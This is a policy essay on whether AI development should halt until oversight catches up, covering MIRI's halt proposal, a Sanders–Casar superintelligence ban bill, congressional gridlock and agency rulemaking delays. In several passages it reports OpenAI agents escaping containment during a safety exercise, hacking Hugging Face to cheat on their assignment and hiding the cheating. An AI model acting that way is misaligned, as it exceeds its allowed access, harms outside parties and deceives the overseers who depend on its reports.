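If oversight always arrives after a technology is in use, and a single mistake could be irreversible, then development has to wait for oversight. Governments improve incremental oversight by learning from incidents, which works only if people survive the early ones. Supporters of a halt doubt that people would survive a failure of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

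AI developers can be slow to discover incidents involving their own systems, as a case made public in July 2026 shows. More than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A company cannot report an incident it doesn't know about, so a reporting duty would not have alerted the government during those two weeks.

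### MIRI's argument

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, make a detailed case for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They begin by noting that an automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that nobody can adjust these numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers have also failed at easier versions of this task, since users can still persuade models to bypass their safeguards, and models still lie and exploit loopholes. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human interests, before they build superintelligence.

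Some advocates of a halt cite a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Governments already impose strict precautions on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison makes a fair point about consistency, but engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from records of failed parts. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, so the 10% figure only summarizes opinion.

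Institutional lag is only part of the case for a halt. Scher and colleagues say that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either, so a faster agency would still have no adequate rule to write. They therefore want a halt to last until researchers solve the problem, which could take decades.

Advocates of a halt also reject resilience as a substitute for halting. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could get the new capability first.

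Advocates of a halt argue that waiting for clearer signs of danger would make one harder to achieve. Governments only have to control training until a dangerous model exists, but after that they also have to control who runs it. The number of chips they would have to find also grows each year.

### When waiting pays

Economists can defend delay without assuming that a catastrophe is likely. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may also do serious damage, and society learns about the danger over time. In their model, society does best by adopting the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster calls for slower adoption. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt it too quickly. This supports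 caution about using a technology, which is a weaker measure than halting its development.

An example with invented figures shows what a halt has to achieve. Suppose a year of development yields benefits worth 10 and carries a 5% chance of an irreversible loss of 500, which makes the expected loss 25 (0.05 × 500). If waiting a year is certain to reveal the danger in time, it avoids an expected loss of 25 but forgoes benefits worth 10.

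But the year might reveal nothing. If it reveals the danger with probability *q*, waiting saves 25*q* on average, so waiting is worthwhile when 25*q* exceeds 10, or when *q* exceeds 0.4. This argument holds only if the loss is irreversible, because otherwise people could go ahead and repair the damage once it appeared.

The example depends on disputed numbers. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is 5, and waiting would lose more than it saved even if it were certain to reveal the danger. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, makes a similar objection, calling AI's benefits tangible and many of its most dire risks speculative (ITIF 2026).

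*q* is also a problem for MIRI. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, which implies that a year spent studying today's models would probably not reveal them. That helps explain why they want a long halt, which costs more. Twenty years at 10 a year comes to 200, so at a 5% risk the loss would have to exceed 4,000 to justify the halt, even if the wait were sure to succeed. They would presumably answer that extinction is worse than any such figure.

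### The Sanders and Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently halt one kind of AI and temporarily pause a wider group.

The permanent part of the bill forbids anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The later wording is narrower because a system that only matched people would no longer count.

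The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the threshold at which the EU's extra duties begin. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement estimates that about 30 models had passed that threshold by 2025. The pause would therefore stop work on successors to the leading models but not affect smaller systems.

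Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of independent experts would advise the department on technical matters.

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because a ban triggered by deception alone could cover systems that companies have already built. OpenAI's agents, for example, had already tried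 to conceal their cheating.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which generally means forced dissolution. The new department would also have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also lists export controls as a way to prevent its development abroad.

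The pause reverses the default for the most advanced AI, because developers would have to wait until the department had hired its staff and written its rules. They would want Congress to fund the department quickly, whereas today they may benefit if it never opens. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by withholding money or blocking appointments, and even a few vacancies might be enough, since the department has to be fully staffed. Pressure to end the pause could also produce poor rules, because the reported condition for ending it includes no test of whether the rules would work.

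Sanders had tried a stricter version of the same idea in March 2026. His U.S. Senate (2026) bill on data centres would stop new construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that its sponsors wanted to allow time for federal safeguards. Once enacted, the moratorium would have stayed in force as long as any veto point blocked that law. The September bill needs Congress to act only once, and then lets an agency decide when the pause ends.

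### Other countries and secret projects

ITIF also objects that a pause by the United States would not lead China to stop. MIRI largely accepts this objection to a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer might reach the same point in a couple of years.

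In the worked example, the expected loss is 25. If foreign developers account for 60% of it and don't pause, an American pause could reduce that loss by at most 10, which equals the cost of the pause.

Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States and China could do the same for AI (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But the bill would start the American pause before any such treaty existed. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to this. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding law, but it doesn't address what China would do.

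MIRI designed its proposal for the harder case, in which governments distrust each other and some may cheat. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Governments would find existing AI chips and move any group equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. They could track new chips because very few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and only ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs.

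More efficient training would erode both these limits and the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a figure that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. They would therefore also restrict some AI research and check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. The bill's pause has the same weakness, but its ban on superintelligence applies regardless of how much computation a system used.

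Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring could help an authoritarian government, but argue that an unrestrained race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

### How a pause ends

The bill's pause would end when the government is ready, whereas MIRI's would end when the technology is safe. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, provided there are also strong controls on misuse. By that standard the bill's pause could end much too early, since a fully staffed department still might not know how to make a superintelligence safe.

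The permanent ban would outlast the pause, but officials would have to recognise when a new model was about to breach it. Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will develop. The department would have the same trouble as auditors under incremental oversight, and people could go to prison based on its judgement.

A halt under MIRI's conditions could last indefinitely, because the experts might never agree. The proposed agreement also lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice. A government that suspected a secret foreign project might leave and build superintelligence itself, and Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could face this choice.

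### Whether a slow legislature could enact a halt

A Congress that has struggled to agree on modest AI rules seems unlikely to pass a much stronger bill. Cappelletti thought the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026, and President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Some groups worried about superintelligence also had reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

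The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis, a near miss or a surge in public support suddenly creates it. This is plausible, but a halt would then have to wait for an alarming event that people survive, and its supporters want to avoid that kind of delay.

Another reply is that a prohibition needs less technical detail than a regulatory code. Congress could set a training limit in one sentence, whereas the FRONTIER Act needs evaluators, a benchmark for acceptable risk and an office to run the system. This advantage holds for a simple domestic halt but shrinks once other countries have to verify compliance. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, has fifteen articles in a report of more than fifty pages.

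The simplicity of a ban also shortens only one stage of the delay. In the earlier 72-month example, an immediate prohibition would remove the 18 months of rule-writing and cut the total to 54. But if legislators took 48 months instead of 24 to decide on something so drastic, the total would rise to 78 months, six months longer than the ordinary rule would take.

MIRI describes a staged route to its agreement. The United States and China would first track chips at home and share limited information, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. Supporters of incremental oversight could accept most of the early stages, but the two sides disagree about how much time remains. Scher and colleagues warn that superintelligence may be close and that verification gets harder the longer governments wait.

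## How quickly Congress can act, and what makes it act

Every approach to AI eventually needs Congress to act, even if only to pass a narrow statute against catastrophic harm. Congress has passed enormous laws within three weeks of a shock, but it took 28 years to write an effective law against steamboat boiler explosions.

### From committee to president

A bill starts in a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The Senate's main AI safety talks stalled at this point in September 2026. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and both said the committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said the delay frustrated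 him, so a bill can stall in committee even when the chair wants one.

In the House, the Speaker controls which bills reach the floor. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, signalled in September that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, but members of the majority party rarely want to defy their leaders.

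The Senate can pass most bills by a simple majority, but opponents can prolong the debate before the final vote indefinitely (a filibuster), and it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. On 30 September 2026, Democrats blocked a bill meant to shield Americans from the energy costs of data centres, although it had passed the House with wide support from both parties. The vote was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, 2026).

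Both chambers also have to pass identical text, so a bill that passes one can fail in the other or in negotiations over the differences. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, as Alhurra's *Vetoes and Filibusters* (2026) explains. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders and Casar ban in the last weeks of its term, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

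A bill can have fairly good odds at each stage and still be unlikely to become law. With a hypothetical 70% chance at each of five veto points, its overall chance would be about 17% (0.7⁵). The actual rate is far lower. Members introduced about 15,000 bills in the 2021–22 Congress, and 362 (roughly 2.4%) became law. In the next Congress, 274 of about 16,000 did (1.7%). These percentages understate the chances of a serious proposal, because members introduce many bills just to show where they stand and leaders fold others into larger packages.

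Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 25 federal AI laws passed between 2016 and 2025, the most of any G20 country. The count treats a large bill with several AI provisions as one law, and it excludes bills that were not enacted, so it gives no success rate. The 2024 edition, which used a different method, found 181 AI bills proposed in Congress in 2023. State legislatures passed 150 AI laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020.

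The number of laws is also a poor measure of how much they restrict. One of the 25 is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored that bill too, and it became law within a year of when they first introduced it. But hardly anyone defends the practice it forbids, and it didn't require any developer to stop training a model.

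### The gridlock interval

Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why Congress often leaves a policy alone even when most members dislike it. If we apply his argument to AI, we can number the 100 senators from 1 to 100 by how strictly they want to regulate it, with 100 the strictest. A senator votes for any proposal that would move policy closer to his or her number, and a proposal needs 60 votes to pass.

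Suppose policy stands at 45 and someone proposes moving it to 50. Senators 48 to 100 are closer to 50, so the proposal gets 53 votes, short of the 60 needed. Even a tiny step up would win only the 55 senators from 46 to 100, and a step down would win at most the 44 below 45. Policy therefore stays at 45, and it would also stay put at any other point from 41 to 60. The Senate can act only when policy is below 41, where senators 41 to 100 all want stricter rules, or above 60, where senators 1 to 60 all want looser ones. Krehbiel called the range where policy cannot move the "gridlock interval".

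A shock changes what an existing law achieves. Suppose a law produced an outcome of 50 until a new technology made it less protective. If the outcome slips to 45, a majority of senators want to repair the law but cannot, so everyone else absorbs the change. If the outcome drops to 35, it is outside the interval, and the Senate can repair the law in part. Senator 41, who supplies the sixtieth vote, will accept nothing beyond 47, because 47 is as far from 41 as 35 is. The Senate can restore the old outcome of 50 only if the shock has pushed the outcome below 32.

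A president who would veto any tightening widens the stuck range from 41–60 to 34–60. Supporters then need 67 votes, so the deciding vote moves from senator 41 to senator 34. An outcome of 35, which the Senate could otherwise have improved, stays where it is.

Congress will be in roughly this position in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. According to Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (2026), they will have 56 Senate seats, including two independents who caucus with them, and NBC News estimated a House majority of 259 to 176. If united, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto with everyone voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The veto matters more here because, as McQue reported in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*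 (2026), Democrats will face stiff opposition from an administration with a hands-off policy towards AI.

Real senators' views are unevenly spread, which could help. Sarah Binder, a scholar of gridlock at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might move far enough from the Democrats' starting point to attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the middle. A dozen would be enough for the Senate's part of a veto override, but the bill would be weaker.

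The single line is a bigger simplification, because a senator may want strict rules on children's chatbots and none on model training. Touchberry's *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (2026) describes lawmakers as divided on AI even within their own parties. A bill that combines several issues can sometimes get 60 votes when a bill on any one of them could not.

The data centre vote does not fit the model well either. Under the model, senators who want stricter rules should accept a weak bill as better than none, but Democrats blocked this one, saying it did not go far enough, five weeks before an election they won. They had been holding out for leverage all year. In June they let a surveillance power lapse, and Jalonick (2026), in *Emboldened Senate Democrats block even bipartisan bills in hardball approach*, described them as blocking even traditionally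 bipartisan bills. Such bargaining can delay a law that 60 senators would prefer to the status quo.

### Attention and disasters

Congress also has to notice that an outcome has changed. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that congressional leaders can attend to only a few subjects at once and leave the rest to specialists, usually a committee, an agency and the industry concerned. While these groups share a view of the subject, policy changes little. It can change abruptly when outsiders redefine the issue and take it to other committees, the courts or the states. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

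Nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main examples. In the 1950s, specialists promoted it as progress, with little interference. Critics later presented it as a danger and found sympathetic hearings elsewhere. Within a few years, the specialists had lost control. In later work, they found a similar pattern in federal budgets. Most programmes changed very little from year to year and a few changed enormously, with fewer moderate changes than in a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner attributed this to friction, meaning that rules that block small corrections let pressure build until Congress makes a large one.

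The theory describes the pattern of change but not its timing, so people should be cautious about predicting AI law from the recent record. Several years without a major statute could be followed by a sudden one next year or by another decade without one.

Thomas Birkland studied what can set off a burst. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come. The harm is concentrated in a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 met every condition. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill.

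Birkland also found that attention alone was not enough. Hurricanes drew plenty of attention but produced little pressure for new prevention policy, partly because few organised groups had proposals ready. Oil spills did have such groups, which could draw on years of failed bills. If he is right, AI bills may be useful even if they fail, and the text of the FRONTIER Act may become law after a later accident.

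The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and suggested worse to come, but OpenAI was slow to discover it, and it harmed a company rather than a town. Solender reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" when they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. They had a text ready, as Birkland would advise, but did not get a vote before the recess. Job losses spread over thousands of employers would fit the definition even less well.

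### Slow statutes and fast ones

Six cases show how much the speed of Congress varies. Timing starts from the date of the shock or, when the shock has no obvious date, from the first bill.

| Subject | Start | Statute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Explosion of the *Aetna*, 1824 | 1852 | 28 years |
| Genetic discrimination | First House bill, 1995 | 2008 | 13 years |
| Self-driving cars | House passes a bill, 2017 | None by the end of 2025 | Over 8 years |
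| Atomic energy | Hiroshima, August 1945 | August 1946 | 1 year |
| Bank rescue | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 days |
| Pandemic relief | National emergency, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 days |

Steamboats are the oldest case. The House ordered an inquiry after the *Aetna* blew up near New York, and the government later paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. The institute reported in 1836. Two years later, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed well over a hundred people, Congress passed its first steamboat safety law. The law required inspections but set no standard for a sound boiler, and boats kept exploding. In 1852, Congress finally required pressure tests and licences for engineers and pilots. The historian John Burke recounts the episode in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966).

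The research came 16 years before the effective law, so ignorance accounts for only part of the delay. Some members also doubted that the federal government should interfere with private property on this scale. The weak law of 1838 did not prevent a stronger one, which gives some support to incremental oversight, but the stronger law took 14 more years to pass, and many more people died in the meantime.

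Control of the agenda was the main obstacle during the 13 years it took to pass a law against genetic discrimination. The gridlock interval cannot explain this delay. Louise Slaughter, a Democratic representative from New York, introduced a bill in 1995 to stop health insurers from using people's genetic information against them. The Senate passed versions by 95 to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005, but House leaders never brought either to a vote, and business groups opposed the bill. Democrats took over the House in 2007, and it passed the bill that spring by 420 to 3. A single senator then held it up for months before it became law in 2008.

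The genetics bill advanced after years of delay because the leadership changed, which offers some hope to the new majority of 2027. But President George W. Bush supported that bill, while President Trump opposes much of what Democrats want to do about AI.

Manufacturers wanted Congress to pass the self-driving car bill that the House approved in 2017, because it would have exempted many more cars from existing safety standards and stopped states from regulating vehicle design. A group of Democratic senators blocked the Senate's version over safety concerns. Companies kept developing the technology without the law and launched driverless taxis with state permission, while federal safety officials used their existing powers to demand crash reports and order recalls.

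When Congress acted fast, the president wanted the law, everyone could see the harm, and each day of delay clearly did more damage. The House rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, the Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that afternoon, and the House approved an amended version four days later. Rejecting an AI safety bill produces no comparable immediate, measurable drop.

The laws also required little of any industry. The bank rescue authorised up to $700 billion to support financial firms, and the pandemic relief act provided about $2.2 trillion for households, businesses and hospitals. They had opponents, but they forced hardly anyone to give up a profitable business. The terrorism insurance law that followed the September 2001 attacks also used federal money to keep a private market going.

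The Atomic Energy Act, an apparent exception, barred private companies from owning the material for bombs or reactors. The government had built the atomic industry itself during the war, so Congress was keeping a state monopoly and had no private investors to dispossess. In 1954 it let companies build and own reactors under licence. A halt to AI development, by contrast, would apply to firms that already have shareholders, customers and a great deal of money.

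After the financial crisis hit, Congress took 18 days to rescue the banks and 22 months to pass the Dodd–Frank Act, which regulated them. Dodd–Frank then left agencies to write hundreds of detailed rules. Both laws responded to the same emergency, so the difference in speed probably came from what each law did and how urgently people needed it.

Senate procedure also makes spending easier to pass than regulation. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass qualifying tax and spending measures by a simple majority, but a licensing system or a ban would ordinarily need 60 votes. Stevenson notes that the president can still veto a reconciliation bill, so the process would not get a Democratic AI bill enacted in 2027 even if part of the bill qualified.

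Congress sometimes regulates quickly. Solender observes that cross-party cooperation now revives mostly in crises, and lists three laws from 2021 and 2022. Two were mainly spending laws, which provided $1.2 trillion for infrastructure and $280 billion for semiconductors and research. The third was the first major gun safety law in decades. Congress passed it a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. It tightened background checks for buyers under 21 and funded mental health services, but left manufacturers free to make and sell the same weapons.

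None of the fast laws among these famous examples stopped a private industry from developing its product, though so few cases cannot establish a rule. A halt to AI would therefore require Congress to do something unusual at a speed it has reached only on easier tasks.

### Whether the delay is a choice

Perhaps Congress is slow because some people want it to be. Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale, developed the idea of policy drift in a 2004 article on American social policy. A law can stay the same while the world changes, so that it does less and less of what it once did. People who like the new result can keep it by stopping others from updating the law, without having to win a vote to repeal it. For example, the federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has removed about a third of its value.

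Distinguishing drift from honest gridlock requires an available update, someone who gains from blocking it, and evidence that they blocked it. AI easily meets the first condition, since members of Congress have written plenty of bills. Johnson's decision to hold no House vote in September is also a fairly clear refusal. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

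AI companies spend money to influence the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and about $0.7 million respectively the year before. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent more than $26 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. But the industry is divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

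Congress is also hearing more from companies. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. The share from non-profits and other groups also grew, from 26% to 38%, so critics of the industry still testify.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 randomly chosen issues on which people lobbied the federal government. Policy had not changed after four years on about six in ten of them. The side with more money won only slightly more often, and the strongest advantage was defending the existing policy. The study may understate the influence of money because its sample could not include issues that lobbyists had kept off the agenda.

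A bias towards the status quo helps AI companies when they oppose a law, but it also makes the laws they want harder to pass. The car industry never got its self-driving bill, and in 2025 the Senate struck a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill, even though many technology companies wanted it. These failures suggest that money alone doesn't buy legislation. Veto points make it much easier to block a bill than to enact one, and blocking is usually enough for AI developers because their work is allowed unless a law restricts it.

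So far, public opinion has not overcome this. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters in exit polls called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a licence, and a majority that broad is bound to split once a bill has to specify which.

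Investors may have expected the election to matter more. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, and Smith (2026) interprets the fall as a response to the new Congress in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. If that is even partly right, shareholders had placed considerable value on Congress doing nothing, as one would expect if drift benefits the companies. This is weak evidence, though, because share prices fall for many reasons.

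The AI record seems to combine both explanations. Some leaders refused to act and said so, but Cruz and Klobuchar say they were trying to agree and had not succeeded. Democrats could make the difference clearer in 2027. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute expects them to pass some popular bills knowing that Trump will veto them. A veto would show who had refused to act, though it would not protect anyone from AI.

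### The Senate's dispute over an AI committee

Soon after the midterms, Senate Democrats began to argue about where AI bills should start. On 19 November 2026, during the contest for majority leader, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI and should consider a select committee, a panel devoted to one subject. He also asked for a plan from the first day, and suggested independent evaluation of AI models and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

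Others in Congress had already proposed a select committee. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan one in September, as Keith reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona had also urged one, to examine national security, jobs, children's safety and energy use, according to the Office of Senator Gallego. Ted Lieu had privately suggested to Democratic leaders that the House create a counterpart. The day after Hickenlooper's letter, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how best to establish guardrails quickly.

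AI overlaps with the work of many existing committees, including Commerce, Judiciary and Banking, and each can claim part of a broad bill and delay it. A chair who would lose influence to a new panel has a reason to oppose it. Chairs are also powerful senators, because parties give seniority the most weight when choosing them, as Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains.

Schumer tried to work through these committees once before, in 2023, when he was majority leader. He announced a framework for AI law and asked committee chairs to draft proposals with their Republican counterparts. He wanted to regulate AI before it caused serious problems, which 6abc's *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space* called a relatively new approach for Congress. That July he predicted a package within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites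 Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The Senate AI Working Group he led eventually produced a roadmap of recommendations, many addressed to the committees, but no comprehensive law followed.

Hickok and Rotenberg blame a different mistake, holding much of the discussion in private. They want the next leader to hold open hearings. Open hearings would let outsiders see who was blocking a bill and why, but they might also make senators less willing to compromise.

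A select committee's powers determine whether it would remove a veto point. In October 1945, the Senate created a special committee on atomic energy under Brien McMahon. The committee wrote and reported the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act, keeping the subject away from a military committee that favoured a different approach. The House created a select committee on global warming in 2007 but gave it no power to report bills. An existing committee wrote the main climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate.

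Hickenlooper's letter asks for a committee with "power and resources" but also says the panel could complement the existing ones, which leaves open whether it would have authority over bills. A panel that only complemented them could hold hearings and build expertise while Commerce and Judiciary kept control of the bills. The panel is supposed to shorten the process, but senators might then delay acting until they had its findings.

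Schumer kept his position, and the Senate Democratic Caucus's 3 December announcement, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026), lists no post for AI. The new majority will replace Cruz as chair of Commerce in any case. A select committee could start investigating without the president's consent, but any bill it wrote would need four Republican senators to reach a final vote and eleven to override a veto.

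## How long regulators take once they have the power

An AI bill that becomes law will probably leave much of the detail to an agency, and the lag continues while the agency works it out. American regulators have taken between 15 months and 19 years to write a single workplace safety standard.

### From proposal to lawsuit

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and then publishes a final rule that responds to the important ones. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews the draft before the agency proposes it and again before it becomes final. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court can strike it down if it is arbitrary or goes beyond the agency's powers.

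Much of the work comes before an agency proposes a rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this work at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). OSHA must show, one industry at a time, that employers have the technical means to meet a standard and can afford it. Its staff visit workplaces to find out, but only with the employer's permission. A survey of an industry takes at least a year to develop and clear with the White House. If a standard would cost many small businesses a lot, OSHA must also consult a panel of them, which adds several months.

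GAO found that the 58 significant standards OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, with 54 months before the proposal and 39 after it. If developers release a new generation of models every six months, they would release more than fifteen generations in that time. OSHA began work on a standard for construction scaffolds in 1977, proposed it in 1986 and finished it in 1996.

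OSHA's fastest standard took 15 months and updated the exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once. A court later threw it out because OSHA had not justified the limit for each chemical separately. Taking longer did not guarantee that a standard would last. OSHA spent more than eight years on a standard for ergonomics, and Congress cancelled it within months.

The experts and officials GAO interviewed blamed OSHA's delays on procedures that Congress and presidents had added since 1980, changes in the agency's priorities, and unusually demanding court review. After losing two court cases over benzene, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent standard for the chemical.

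Deadlines seem to make regulators faster. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the OSHA standards, and those took 55 months on average, so the other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. But Congress had also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines don't account for the whole difference.

OSHA takes about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a trade press report on a Senate hearing about OSHA's delays.

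### The ossification thesis

Many legal scholars think rulemaking in general has become too slow. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews had made it so rigid that agencies were looking for ways around it. He noted that the Federal Trade Commission needed one to two years to turn a proposal into a final rule in the early 1960s, whereas an average rule might take five years at the time he was writing. In a later piece for the Center for Progressive Reform, he partly blamed "hard look" review, in which judges closely examine a rule's technical basis.

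The thesis became popular before anyone had tested it much. One early test, a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules mentioned in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data on all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and largely rejected the thesis. But their data began after the supposed slowdown, so they could not compare rulemaking before and after it.

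Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, compared how quickly the Department of the Interior, which looks after federal land and wildlife, finished its rules in two periods. Up to 1975, it finished about 80% of them within 200 days of proposing them and about 90% within a year. From 1976 to 1990, it finished only about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and it took roughly two years to reach 90%.

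Rulemaking did slow down, but Yackee and Yackee regard the later pace as acceptable. Most rules still took less than the two years that McGarity had treated as normal in the 1960s, and fewer than 1% took five years. The department also proposed over 50% more rules a year than before and abandoned hardly any more of them. Some of the extra time went into explaining decisions. The average final rule from the department's National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014.

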